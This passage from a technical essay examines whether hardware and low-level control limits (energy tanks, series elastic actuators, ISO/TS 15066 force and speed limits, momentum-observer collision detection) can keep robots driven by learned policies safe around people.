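Neither paper proves passivity. *OmniVIC* states in one sentence that the system remains stable under standard assumptions if the gains are bounded and filtered and do not change too often. The energy equation shows that these conditions do not guarantee passivity. Raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m at a stretch of 5 cm adds 0.9 joules, and nothing limits how many times this may happen. The *OmniVIC* prompt includes an instruction to raise the stiffness in the direction of motion when the robot meets resistance, which is when the spring is most likely to be stretched. Filtering adds the energy more slowly but does not reduce the total at a constant stretch.

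The simulated damping is a separate problem. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the formula in *OmniVIC* sets it to 45 N·s/m, so Colgate and Schenkel's condition would require more than 45 N·s/m of physical damping at the hand. The condition ignores the friction and filtered velocity signals in real arms, and the experiments showed no instability. However, a spring and a damper in the control law do not guarantee that the arm is passive. An energy tank between the model and the controller would handle the stiffness changes, and it would work with any vision-language model because it needs only the current position, velocity and requested gains.

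### How far the first premise holds

The premise is strongest for a policy that can send only positions. If the controller fixes the stiffness and damping, clamps the set-point error and caps the total commanded force, that force cannot exceed the cap even if the network outputs random numbers. An engineer can establish this from a few lines of code without knowing anything about the training data. But the code must be correct, and the policy must be unable to alter it. On the Franka arm, the code would also run in ordinary software, because the arm's rated safety functions do not include a force limit.

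If the policy can change the stiffness, the premise holds only if the controller also has an energy tank or an equivalent limit, and neither vision-language system has one. If the policy outputs torques, the only remaining restriction is the torque limit. That limit is weak for a robot that works next to people, because it allows a force of 145 newtons at a reach of 0.6 m.

Limiting energy is harder than limiting force, because useful work needs energy. Lifting a 3 kg pan by a metre takes 29 joules. If the robot put the same energy into moving an effective mass of 4 kg, the hand would reach 3.8 m/s. A single energy limit high enough for the lift therefore also allows a dangerous swing. A separate speed limit prevents this, since at 0.25 m/s the same 4 kg has only 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, however much work the arm has done on the pan. Premise 1 is therefore most defensible as limits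 on both commanded force and speed.

Even this pair does not limit the peak force of an impact. In the first milliseconds after the hand hits something, the force depends mainly on the hand's speed, its effective mass and the softness of the surfaces. The controller may not yet have taken a measurement, and its virtual spring cannot act until it does, but a mechanical spring in the joint can act sooner because it needs no measurement.

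## Compliant actuation

Compliant actuation means a drive that yields mechanically under load, through a spring or a low-friction transmission. Unlike the virtual spring of an impedance controller, a mechanical spring in a joint needs no measurement before it yields, and it keeps yielding if the software crashes or the power fails. Compliant actuation seems well suited to the separation argument, because no command from the policy can alter a steel spring.

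A compliant joint yields under load but can still exert its full force. Suppose a joint with a maximum torque of 87 Nm drives its link through a spring of 200 Nm per radian. If the link presses against a wall while the motor keeps turning, the spring winds up by 0.44 radians and then transmits the full 87 Nm, the same steady torque as without the spring. The spring does change how quickly the force builds up, how much of the motor's inertia takes part in an impact, and how much energy the joint stores.

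### Reflected inertia

Most electric motors deliver high power only at high speed, so builders put gears between the motor and the joint. With a gear ratio of $N$, the rotor turns $N$ times as fast as the joint. If the rotor's inertia is $J$ and the joint turns at speed $\dot q$, the rotor's kinetic energy is

$$\tfrac12 J\,(N\dot q)^2 = \tfrac12\,(N^2 J)\,\dot q^2$$

The joint therefore behaves as if it had an extra inertia of $N^2J$, called the motor's reflected inertia. Behind a 100:1 gear, a small rotor of 0.0001 kg·m² adds 1 kg·m² at the joint. At a hand 0.5 m from the axis, this feels like a mass of $N^2J/r^2$, or 4 kg, on top of the arm's own mass. Behind a 10:1 gear, the same rotor adds 0.01 kg·m² at the joint, or 0.04 kg at the hand.

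Gears also add friction and play. Pratt and Williamson (1995), in *Series Elastic Actuators*, warned that friction and reflected inertia together can damage whatever the robot hits unexpectedly. A shock at the hand can also break the gear teeth, because it has to accelerate the rotor through them.

### A spring between the gearbox and the link

Pratt and Williamson's remedy, the series elastic actuator, has a spring between the gearbox and the link, contrary to the engineering rule that the connection between a motor and its load should be as stiff as possible. When the link hits something, it slows down at once, but the rotor keeps turning and winds up the spring. The rotor acts on the link only through the spring's torque, which takes time to build, so in a fast impact the motor's inertia adds to the contact force late.

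The spring also serves as a force sensor. If $\theta$ is the angle of the gearbox output, $q$ the angle of the link and $K_s$ the spring's stiffness, the torque on the link is $\tau = K_s(\theta - q)$. A controller can then regulate torque by regulating an angle, which is easier to do accurately through gears than regulating torque directly. Pratt and Williamson also showed that the complete actuator is passive, and therefore stable in contact with any passive object, if the force controller limits its integral gain at low frequencies.

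Their prototype had a 66:1 gearbox, a reflected inertia of 0.02 kg·m² and a spring of 34 Nm per radian. The motor and spring had a natural frequency of $\omega_n = \sqrt{34/0.02}$, which is 41 radians per second or about 7 Hz. This frequency determines the price of the spring. If something holds the link still while the controller varies the torque at frequency $\omega$, the motor torque, expressed at the joint, must be

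$$\tau_m = \tau\left(1 - \frac{\omega^2}{\omega_n^2}\right)$$

At 20 Hz, the motor must produce about eight times the torque that reaches the link, because most of the torque goes into accelerating the rotor back and forth.

Motor speed also limits how quickly the actuator can change its torque. Changing the torque means changing the spring's deflection, so the motor has to move even if the link doesn't. To vary the torque by ±3.4 Nm, the prototype's spring must deflect by ±0.1 radians. Doing this ten times a second requires a peak speed of 6.3 radians per second at the gearbox output. A spring ten times as stiff would require only 0.63 radians per second.

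Robinson (2000), in *Design and Analysis of Series Elasticity in Closed-loop Actuator Force Control*, measured the effect on two larger actuators. Both could follow force commands of about 180 newtons up to 30 to 35 Hz. At full force, the limit fell to 8 Hz for the electric actuator and 25 Hz for the hydraulic one. Robinson's analysis also shows that when something shakes the output slowly, the controller makes the actuator feel like a modest mass. As the shaking gets faster, the controller has less effect, until the actuator feels like its physical spring.

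The low bandwidth limits how suddenly a policy can apply a large force, but also how suddenly the controller can remove one. It can also reduce performance. NASA's humanoid Valkyrie used series elastic actuators in its arms, torso and legs, partly to protect the robot and nearby objects in unexpected collisions. Paine, Mehling and colleagues report in *Actuator Control for the NASA-JSC Valkyrie Humanoid Robot* that the team replaced the leg springs with rigid parts several weeks before a 2013 robotics competition to try to improve walking. Any safety evidence that relied on the springs no longer applies after such a change, even though the robot looks the same and may run the same policy.

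### Adjustable springs and low gear ratios

Variable-stiffness joints are designed to avoid a fixed compromise on stiffness. Some use two motors that pull against each other like muscles. Others use one motor to set the position and another to adjust the spring. *Kick it with Elasticity* (Haddadin, Laue and colleagues, 2009) describes a joint of the second kind from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In its softest setting, the stiffness rose from zero to 37 Nm per degree as the joint deflected. In its stiffest setting, it ranged from 5.5 to 55 Nm per degree. With a rigid part in place of the spring mechanism, it was about 520 Nm per degree.

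A variable-stiffness joint can be stiff for precise work and soft for fast movement, but it needs an additional motor, and a soft setting brings the spring closer to the end of its travel. If a policy chooses the setting, stiffening a deflected spring adds energy to it, which is the same problem as in impedance control, now in hardware.

A low-gear-ratio drive reduces the $N^2$ factor directly. It needs no spring, so it stores almost no elastic energy and responds quickly to force commands. A person pushing on the joint can turn the motor, even with the power off, unless a brake holds it. However, at a tenth of the gear ratio, the same motor needs ten times the current for the same joint torque, and its windings produce a hundred times the heat. Builders therefore use larger motors, whose greater rotor inertia offsets some of the reduction in reflected inertia. A rotor with ten times the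 inertia behind a 10:1 gear is equivalent to 0.4 kg at 0.5 m, a tenth of the mass in the 100:1 example. In 1995, Pratt and Williamson considered motors without gears feasible for industrial robots but too weak for their weight in mobile robots.

### Soft joints in a collision

Softer joint springs do not make a blow gentler when the arm is already light, according to crash tests that DLR researchers ran at the German Automobile Club's test centre. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes tests in which a 14 kg arm struck the head of a car crash-test dummy at up to 2 m/s, with an effective mass of about 4 kg. The arm had no deliberate springs, but its gears and torque sensors gave it some elasticity. The force peak lasted only 6 to 10 ms and was practically over before the joint torque began to rise, which suggests that this elasticity was already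 enough to keep the motor out of the impact.

The team then simulated the impact with three joint stiffnesses. The Head Injury Criterion, an index that car safety engineers compute from head acceleration, was 28.8 in all three.

A rough calculation shows why a softer joint would do little to reduce the peak force. The DLR soccer study models the joint elasticity of the same arm as a spring of 13,000 N/m at the hand. If the link stopped dead, a motor still moving at 2 m/s would deflect this spring by 16 mm in 8 ms, producing a force of about 210 N. The contact forces in the crash tests were in the kilonewton range. Making the joint ten times softer would therefore remove at most 190 N, most of it after the peak. The existing elasticity already largely isolates the motor from the impact, so the peak force comes mainly from the mass of the link.

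This result applies to fast impacts on hard parts of the body, but not to very stiff, heavy industrial robots, whose motors contribute to the impact. Softer tissue lengthens the contact, which gives the joint spring time to act. In Haddadin and colleagues' simulation of a robot kicking someone in the abdomen at 7.5 m/s, the link weighed 4 kg and the motor added 13 kg. With a joint ten times stiffer than the DLR arm's, the link and motor struck as one mass, and the force clearly exceeded the study's limit of 2.5 kilonewtons. At the DLR arm's stiffness, the motor's push came about 50 ms after the link's. Braking the motor after detecting the collision reduced this later push to about the level of the first.

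A spring can therefore give software more time to react, but only to the part of the collision that the motor causes. *New insights concerning intrinsic joint elasticity for safety* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2010) extends the conclusion to full-scale robots in general, reporting that adding elasticity to conventional joints that are already considerably elastic does not reduce impact forces or the head injury index. Most of the evidence comes from one institute, and the stiffness comparison is a one-dimensional simulation, but the difference in timing is large enough that the conclusion is unlikely to depend on details.

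Softness helps more when it is closer to the person. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) lists soft covering as an effective measure against such impacts. A 54 kg industrial robot in the same test series scored even lower on the head injury index than the light arm, because its tool was mounted on a flange that breaks away under load. Only the flange and tool, 1.4 kg together, took part in the impact.

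### What the spring gives back

A steel spring stores energy $\tfrac12 k\delta^2$, as a virtual one does, so at 87 Nm the 200 Nm per radian spring from the earlier example holds 19 joules. The first joint of the DLR arm has a stiffness of about 350 Nm per degree (20,000 Nm per radian) and would hold 0.2 joules at the same torque. If the obstacle gives way, 19 joules can accelerate an effective mass of 4 kg to about 3 m/s. An energy tank in the controller can prevent it from adding energy to the spring, but can't remove the energy already stored there.

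The DLR researchers used this effect deliberately to kick a football. Their variable-stiffness joint had a motor limited to 200 degrees per second, but its link reached 490, or 2.45 times the motor's speed and six times the kinetic energy. The positioning motor swung the link back and then reversed, while the joint's second motor stiffened the spring to add more energy. The study gives the top speed as

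$$\dot q_{\max} = \dot\theta_{\max} + \sqrt{\frac{2E_{\max}}{J_{\text{link}}}}$$

where $\dot\theta_{\max}$ is the motor's maximum speed at the joint, $E_{\max}$ the maximum energy in the spring and $J_{\text{link}}$ the link's inertia.

A policy could make the link move faster than the motor without learning to kick. In Haddadin and colleagues' idealised model, without friction or torque limits, running the motor forward at full speed for half an oscillation makes the link move twice as fast as the motor. One swing back and forth can make it move four times as fast. Limiting the motor's speed therefore does not limit the speed of the part that hits a person. The safety layer needs a sensor on the link's side of the spring, and the designer has to limit the stored energy in advance, for example with mechanical stops on the deflection. A spring of 200 Nm per radian with stops at 0.1 radians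 stores at most 1 joule, which would add 1.4 radians per second to the motor's speed for a link inertia of 1 kg·m². Without the stops, 19 joules would add 6.2 radians per second.

Stopping is also harder. Mansfeld and Haddadin, in *A comparison of braking strategies for elastic joint robots*, write the energy of an elastic joint, with deflection $\varphi = \theta - q$, as

$$V = \tfrac12 K_s\varphi^2 + \tfrac12 J_{\text{link}}\dot q^2, \qquad \dot V = K_s\,\varphi\,\dot\theta$$

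If the motor stops, $\dot\theta$ is zero and only friction reduces the energy. The paper's example joint has a link inertia of 1.8 kg·m² and a spring stiffness of 207 Nm per radian. Suppose the link is moving at 2 radians per second with the spring relaxed when a protective stop locks the motor. The link travels another 0.19 radians, about 9 cm at a radius of 0.5 m, then swings back at up to its original speed. If the spring has an end stop at 0.1 radians, the link hits it at 1.7 radians per second.

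To brake an elastic joint quickly, the motor must keep moving to draw energy out of the spring. Mansfeld and Haddadin's fastest method requires knowing the joint's stiffness and the link's inertia, while other methods work without these values but take longer. All of them need power and working software, so after a power failure an elastic joint is still soft but has lost its best means of stopping.

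The word "soft" does not describe a drive precisely enough. 1X, for example, claims that its household humanoid NEO has a soft, tendon-driven body. Tendons can let builders move motors out of the limbs, which would reduce the mass that strikes someone, but "soft" could also refer to padding, a low gear ratio, an elastic transmission or a controller setting. To assess the claim, a safety engineer would need the mass of the moving links, the reflected inertia of each joint, the maximum elastic energy and the top speed of the link with the spring fully wound.

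### Springs and learned policies

The angle and speed of the link are enough to predict how a rigid joint will respond to a given motor torque, but the response of an elastic joint also depends on how far its spring is deflected. With Mansfeld and Haddadin's example values, a deflection of 0.1 radians accelerates the link at 11.5 radians per second squared, while a relaxed spring does not accelerate it. A policy that receives only the link's angle and speed gets the same input in both cases. The policy can account for this hidden state only if it also receives the motor angle, the joint torque or a history of past readings.

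A slow policy may be unable to use even that information. The example joint oscillates with a period of 0.59 seconds. A network that runs every 0.4 seconds, as in *LIBERO-RIG*, gets about one and a half readings per oscillation, fewer than the two it needs to identify the frequency. Its corrections can then arrive when the link is already swinging the other way, which enlarges the oscillation. A jump between two action chunks can start the oscillation.

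Valkyrie's joint controllers handled the springs, so its central controller could treat the robot as rigid links with ideal torque sources. Each joint controller measured its spring's deflection and produced the requested torque. A learned policy could use the same interface. This works only for torque changes that the joint controllers can follow, so the limits Robinson measured would still apply to the policy.

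Many walking policies learn in simulation, and if the simulated motors deliver torque instantly, the policy learns a timing that real springs and gears cannot reproduce. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues addressed this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with series elastic joints, by training a neural network to predict the torque the joints would actually produce and using it in the simulator. The resulting policies walked and recovered from falls on the real robot without further training. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) extends the idea to artificial muscles and notes that learned actuator models have spread only slowly beyond four-legged robots.

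A learned actuator model is not always the best choice. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) derived a model from the equations of hydraulics, which had advantages over neural networks when data were scarce. It computes the torques of all 12 actuators in under a microsecond, and a policy trained with it walked on a robot of more than 300 kg. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) also uses systematic actuator models in training, and identifies poorly modelled electrical and mechanical losses as a major cause of inefficient walking on real robots.

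These actuator models run in the simulator, not on the robot, so an error in one cannot raise a motor's torque limit or stretch a spring past its stops. Bounds based on those parts still hold. But the error can make a policy look gentler in simulation than it is on the robot. If a developer uses simulated runs to show how hard a robot hits people, the safety case also depends on the actuator model, which the developer has to check against the real joint under impact as well as during normal walking.

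## Collision analysis and injury limits

The second premise of the separation argument is that the lower layers' limits lie below what causes harm. This premise depends on two calculations. The first converts the robot's speed and mass into a force on a particular body part, and the second compares that force with what the body part tolerates.

### Effective mass

A moving arm does not strike with its whole weight. The effective mass at a contact point, along a direction given by the unit vector $u$, is

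$$m = \frac{1}{u^{\top} J M^{-1} J^{\top} u}$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the contact point and $M$ is the arm's inertia matrix, which relates joint accelerations to joint torques. The denominator is easiest to read from right to left. A force of one newton along $u$ produces the joint torques $J^{\top}u$. These accelerate the joints by $M^{-1}J^{\top}u$, and multiplying by $u^{\top}J$ gives the acceleration of the contact point along $u$. Dividing the force by the acceleration gives a mass.

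Suppose an arm has two 0.5 m links, with a mass of 3 kg at the elbow and 2 kg at the hand. The upper arm points east and the forearm points north. An eastward push on the hand turns only the forearm, so the effective mass is 2 kg. A northward push passes through the forearm to the elbow and turns the upper arm about the shoulder, so the effective mass is 5 kg. A shoulder motor with a reflected inertia of 1 kg·m² raises this to 9 kg. When the arm is straight and the push points along it toward the shoulder, the push can turn neither joint and the formula gives an infinite mass, although a real arm's structure flexes a little.

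The effective mass depends on the arm's pose, which a learned policy controls. A seven-joint arm can change it by swinging its elbow while its hand stays still. An engineer who does not trust the policy has to assume the largest effective mass the arm can present, or compute the value continuously and lower the speed limit as it rises. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, gives a simpler estimate: the payload plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload then has an estimated effective mass of 10 kg.

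### The force of a blow

The usual contact model has two masses and a spring. The robot has effective mass $m_R$, the body part has mass $m_H$, and the soft tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness $k$. If they approach each other at speed $v$, the energy available to compress the tissue is $\tfrac12\mu v^2$, where

$$\mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

is the reduced mass of the pair. At the moment of greatest compression all of this energy is in the spring, which then holds $F^2/(2k)$. Equating the two gives the peak force:

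$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$$

The force peaks after $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\mu/k}$ seconds. For a 10 kg robot and a hand with a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre (N/mm), this takes about 4 ms. For a chest with a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, it takes 28 ms.

The model leaves out damping, the shape of the surfaces and the way tissue stiffens under compression, so it gives only an estimate. *Robot Collisions*, a 2017 survey by Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, simulated a light arm with an effective mass of 4 kg hitting a 4.5 kg head at 2 m/s, with a stiffness of 100 N/mm. The formula gives 920 N for these values, while the survey reports about 500 N. DLR's crash tests with the same family of arm, at speeds up to 2 m/s, produced forces in the kilonewton range. An engineer who needs to know the force to better than a factor of two has to measure it.

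The formula also assumes that the body part is free to recoil. If a table or wall stops it from moving, $m_H$ is in effect infinite and $\mu$ equals the robot's whole effective mass. For the 10 kg robot and the hand, the peak force at a given speed is then 4.2 times as high. The robot may also keep pushing. If its controller pushes with a constant force $F_c$ throughout the contact, the energy balance becomes $\tfrac12 m_R v^2 + F_c x = \tfrac12 k x^2$, where $x$ is the compression, and the peak force is

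$$F = F_c + \sqrt{F_c^2 + m_R k v^2}$$

A free impact ends within milliseconds, but clamping lasts until the robot backs off or somebody frees the person. Engineers therefore assess clamping by both the initial peak force and the force that remains.

### Body-region limits and permitted speed

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits for each region of the body and distinguishes transient contact (a free impact) from quasi-static contact (clamping). Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012), in *Collaborative Robotics*, reported first tests of a device for measuring the forces in robot collisions and evaluated the metrics then proposed by the standards group. The specification appeared in 2016. Engineers usually quote its values of 0.6 kg and 75 N/mm for the mass and stiffness of the hand, and 40 kg and 25 N/mm for those of the chest. In both regions the force limit is 280 N for transient contact and 140 N for quasi-static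 contact.

Rearranging the contact formula gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg and a free hand, $\mu$ is 0.566 kg, the square root is 206 newton-seconds per metre, and the speed limit is 1.36 m/s. For the chest, $\mu$ is 8 kg, the square root is 447 newton-seconds per metre, and the limit is 0.63 m/s. The table repeats the calculation for other effective masses. Its last column is for the case where a hard surface keeps the hand from moving and the motors add no force.

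| Effective mass of robot | Free hand | Chest | Hand against a hard surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 1.50 m/s | 1.28 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| 4 kg | 1.42 m/s | 0.93 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| 10 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| 20 kg | 1.34 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

Making a robot lighter barely raises its permitted speed against a free hand, because the hand is so light that any arm pushes it aside. It raises the permitted speed a lot against a chest or a trapped hand. A payload adds to the moving mass, so it lowers the permitted speed. If the 10 kg robot picks up a 3 kg pan, its permitted speed against a chest falls from 0.63 to 0.57 m/s. The policy determines when the robot picks up the pan, and therefore when the lower limit applies.

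The policy also determines which part of the body the robot might hit. At the 0.63 m/s permitted for a chest, the same robot would strike a head with about 350 newtons, using the survey's values for the head. Under ISO/TS 15066, designers should prevent contact with the head wherever this is reasonably practicable. An engineer can do that in a factory cell by keeping the arm below shoulder height. This is less reliable in a home, where people bend down or sit on the floor and young children's heads are below an adult's shoulder height.

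### Pain and injury

These limits are based on the onset of pain rather than on injury. Pressure limits apply alongside the force limits because a small contact area concentrates the force. The pressure limits are based on tests in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against healthy adult volunteers until it began to hurt. Testing for pain is ethical and repeatable, unlike testing for fractures, and a contact that barely hurts a healthy adult is unlikely to break a bone.

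The Head Injury Criterion score of 28.8 in DLR's simulations is far below car-safety regulators' limits of several hundred. By this injury measure, an arm could safely hit someone in the head at a speed that no pain-based limit would permit. But a low score does not rule out injury, because an edge can break a cheekbone without accelerating the head much. A company that calls its robot safe should state which measure it used, because permitted speeds can differ severalfold between measures.

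Pain limits are the better basis for the separation argument because they leave a margin for errors in the contact model. That margin applies only to people like the test volunteers, but a household robot also operates around elderly people and toddlers. A force that a healthy adult would find merely unpleasant may injure an elderly person with brittle bones or thin skin, and tests on adults cannot set a limit for a toddler.

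A 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's material on contact between people and robots. The revised standard uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot", because the same arm can be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a screwdriver. This weakens one attraction of the separation argument, which is that a manufacturer could sell an arm with complete safety evidence. Contact forces depend on the tool, the payload and the surroundings, and with a general-purpose policy these can change from one instruction to the next.

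### Seven phases of a collision

Speed and mass set the first peak. What happens next depends on whether the robot notices the contact and what it does about it. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer divide the handling of a collision into seven phases:

1. Before the collision, the robot tries to avoid it or to soften it.
2. Detection decides whether a collision is happening.
3. Isolation finds the link, and if possible the point, that is in contact.
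4. Identification estimates the size and direction of the force.
5. Classification decides what kind of contact it is, for example accidental or intentional.
6. Reaction carries out a response, such as stopping, retracting or becoming softer.
7. After the collision, the robot resumes the task or abandons it.

According to the survey, the first phase is unlikely to be enough. People can move about ten times as fast as a typical robot with high gear ratios, so no planner can guarantee that a person and the robot will not collide.

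Detection, isolation and identification use only the physics of the arm, not context. They fit the separation argument well because an engineer can build them once and leave them unchanged under any policy. Classification requires knowing what the robot is trying to do. A force of 40 newtons on the hand may come from a sticking drawer or a person's forearm, and telling them apart depends on the task and the surroundings. Haddadin and colleagues consider deciding how to proceed afterwards a relatively open problem that control alone cannot solve.

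Stopping is the simplest reaction to a collision, but it can be the wrong one, because a robot that stops while clamping someone keeps them clamped. Reversing along the path or letting the joints go slack would be better, but the robot must first detect that it is clamping someone.

### The momentum observer

Most arms have no sensitive skin, so they have to infer contact from their joints. The equation of motion of a rigid arm is

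$$M\ddot q + C\dot q + g = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

where $C$ contains the Coriolis and centrifugal effects, $g$ is the torque due to gravity, $\tau_m$ is the motor torque and $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is the joint torque that outside contact causes. The equation leaves out friction. It seems easy to solve for $\tau_{\text{ext}}$, except that it contains the acceleration $\ddot q$, and robots usually measure only angles. Differentiating an angle twice amplifies every small error. Suppose an encoder has a resolution of 0.1 degrees and the software reads it 500 times a second. A reading that jumps by one step looks like an acceleration of 436 rad/s². At a joint inertia of 0.1 kg·m², this would pass for a blow of 44 Nm.

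The momentum observer avoids the problem by tracking the arm's generalised momentum, $p = M\dot q$, which requires only speeds. Differentiating $p$ gives $\dot p = M\ddot q + \dot M\dot q$. Replacing $M\ddot q$ with the other terms of the equation of motion, and using the identity $\dot M = C + C^{\top}$, gives

$$\dot p = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}} + C^{\top}\dot q - g$$

The acceleration has dropped out. Apart from $\tau_{\text{ext}}$, the controller can compute everything on the right from the motor torques, the joint angles and the joint speeds. It adds these terms up over time to predict the momentum, and compares the prediction with the actual momentum. The difference, multiplied by a gain $K_O$, is the residual:

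$$r = K_O\left[\,p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \left(\tau_m + C^{\top}\dot q - g + r\right)\mathrm{d}s\right]$$

Differentiating this and substituting the expression for $\dot p$ leaves

$$\dot r = K_O\,(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$$

The residual follows the external torque with a lag of about $1/K_O$ seconds. Each joint has its own residual, which the others do not affect. If something strikes the fourth link of a seven-joint arm, the residuals of joints five to seven stay at zero, because a force on link four exerts no torque on the joints beyond it. The controller can therefore identify which link was hit.

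The residual method began as a way to find motor faults. According to De Luca's lecture *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, it needs a correct dynamic model, the commanded torque, and the joint angles and speeds. It does not depend on any particular command or motion, so the commands may come from a hand-written program or a network with billions of parameters. Motor faults and collisions enter the equation in the same place, so the residual cannot distinguish a weak motor from a push. This hardly matters for safety, since the robot should stop in either case.

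A simpler observer tracks only the arm's total energy, so it misses pushes that do no work. This happens when the robot is at rest or when the push is at right angles to the motion. In an experiment reported in the survey, a strong vertical force went undetected both while the arm stood still and while it moved horizontally. If a robot pinned someone against a counter and stopped, this observer would not detect the continuing force. The momentum observer also works at rest, but it cannot detect a force that produces no torque at any joint, such as one that points straight through the joint axes.

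### Thresholds and delays

With a perfect model, any nonzero residual would mean contact. In practice, friction, sensor noise and modelling errors keep the residual nonzero even without contact. The survey's rule for setting each joint's threshold is to run the robot without contact for a while, record the largest residual, and add a small margin. A residual above the threshold counts as a collision. According to the survey, this rule keeps false alarms down but may miss light contacts and detect soft ones late.

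The residual's equation shows how late. If a constant external torque $\tau$ begins at time zero, the residual crosses a threshold $\varepsilon$ after

$$t = \frac{1}{K_O}\ln\frac{\tau}{\tau-\varepsilon}$$

With a gain of 50 per second and a threshold of 4 Nm, a contact torque of 10 Nm triggers the alarm after 10 ms and one of 5 Nm after 32 ms. Doubling the threshold to 8 Nm delays the alarm for the 10 Nm contact to 32 ms, and the 5 Nm contact no longer triggers it.

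A higher gain would speed up detection but also amplify noise. In the survey's simulation of a blow to the head, detection was almost immediate only with gains of at least 500 per second. On the real arm, the usable gains were 25 to 75 per second, which correspond to lags of 40 to 13 ms.

In the next test, the arm hit the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s. The contact lasted about 10 ms, and the collision signal came about 5 ms after the contact force began to rise. The detection threshold and the arm's elastic joints each caused part of this delay. Most of such an impact is over before a robot has detected it and started to brake.

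In another experiment, closer to everyday use, three joints of the arm moved at up to 80 degrees per second, and a person blocked the arm by hitting its fourth link with a hand. The thresholds were 5% of each joint's maximum torque, or 9 Nm at the two joints nearest the base and 4 Nm at the next two, and they caused no false alarms anywhere in the workspace. The observer identified the correct link, and the arm came to rest in about 200 ms. At 0.7 m/s, a robot hand that brakes evenly over 200 ms travels another 7 cm, much more than the thickness of a finger. Detection therefore helps mainly in longer contacts, where it can stop the motors from pushing further.

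### What learned manipulation does to detection

The survey's arm followed smooth planned movements and was not supposed to touch anything, whereas a robot that wipes tables, opens drawers and puts away dishes touches things constantly. If it presses on a sponge with 50 newtons at a reach of 0.6 m, the torque at its base is 30 Nm, more than three times the 9 Nm threshold. The robot would stop whenever it started to wipe unless somebody raised the threshold above 30 Nm. Collision detection at the base joints would then miss a steady push of less than 50 newtons on a person at the same reach.

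A conventional program specifies when the tool will touch the workpiece, so the engineer can make the collision detector insensitive during that contact and sensitive for the rest of the cycle. A learned policy has no such schedule. It could be trained to signal when it predicts contact, but the detector would then depend on those predictions being right. If the policy misclassified a forearm as a cushion, it would signal an expected contact, and the detector would not raise an alarm when the robot hit the arm.

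Grasped objects can also trigger false collision detections, because the observer computes gravity from a model of the arm. If the robot is holding a pan that is not in the model, the observer registers the pan's weight as an external force pulling the hand down. In an experiment reported in the survey, a mass of 2.4 kg, unknown to the observer, was fixed to the arm. The observer correctly estimated an external force of about 23.5 N, even while the arm was moving. This showed that the method can measure forces, but on a robot clearing a table the same force would bias the collision signal. At a reach of 0.6 m the bias is 14 Nm, which exceeds the 9 Nm threshold.

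Suppose an engineer raises the threshold to the equivalent of 40 newtons at the gripper, so that lifting the pan does not set off the alarm. The pan already pulls down with 23.5 newtons, so someone who pushes down on the gripper triggers the alarm at 16.5 newtons. Someone who pushes up has to cancel the pan's weight first, and triggers it only at 63.5 newtons. A person's hand pushes up in this way when the robot sets the pan down on it. A force of 63.5 newtons is well below the 140-newton limit for sustained contact, but if the threshold were again set 16.5 newtons above the load's weight, a load of about 6.3 kg would delay the alarm until the force reached that limit. The survey gives the arm's maximum load as 15 kg.

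The robot can correct the bias by estimating the load after each grasp and adding it to the model. This works if nothing else is touching the arm then. If the gripper has closed on a drawer handle, or on an object that a person is still holding, the estimate will include the pull of the drawer or the person as weight. Once that pull ends, the corrected model is wrong in the other direction.

Collisions are harder still to detect on cheap arms. In *Collision Detection for Low-Cost Robot Manipulators Using Probabilistic Residual Torque Modeling*, Shao, Singh and colleagues at Amazon used a custom 3.2 kg arm with four joints and no torque sensors. Its software could not read the motor currents either, so the observer had to assume that the motors delivered the commanded torque. Cables along the outside of the arm added drag that no model included.

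The team recorded the combined effect of all the sources of error instead of modelling each one. The arm ran through a varied movement for 20 seconds at a time without touching anything, while the software logged each joint's speed and residual. The team then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of overlapping bell curves, to these pairs. In operation, the software reports a collision if the model gives any joint's residual a very low probability at its current speed.

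For the test, someone hit the moving arm in various places with a hand-held force sensor, applying 2 to 20 newtons for 0.2 to 4 seconds. The team set each method's threshold so that it flagged contact 90% of the time the arm was being touched. At that setting, the plain momentum observer raised a false alarm during 17% of the time without contact, compared with 14% for the observer with a conventional friction model and 7% for the mixture model. All the methods had a delay of around 50 ms.

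A false-alarm rate of seven per cent means about four seconds of false alarms in every minute without contact, and a robot that stopped each time would get little done. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such rates may be unacceptable for some uses. But the test was hard because it counted any force above 1.5 newtons as a collision. An engineer who only needs to detect contacts of 100 newtons can set a much looser threshold.

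More seriously, the mixture model describes only how the arm moved during the recording. Those movements contained frequencies up to 0.5 Hz, close to how the team expected to use the arm. A new policy that moves the arm more abruptly will produce combinations of speed and residual that the recording did not contain, and the software will treat them as collisions. The detector's error rate therefore depends partly on the policy, and a developer who replaces the policy has to measure that rate again. The team also expects to retrain the model as parts wear or when the arm carries an object.

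Neither the survey's experiments nor Amazon's used a learned policy, so they do not show how often these detectors would fail in a kitchen. There are physical reasons to expect more false alarms and higher thresholds. A sensible compromise is to respond to a suspected contact with something milder than a full stop, such as a lower speed and a tighter force cap. The robot can then continue to open the drawer, and if it is actually pushing against a person, the force stays within the limit.

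### The lawsuit against Figure AI

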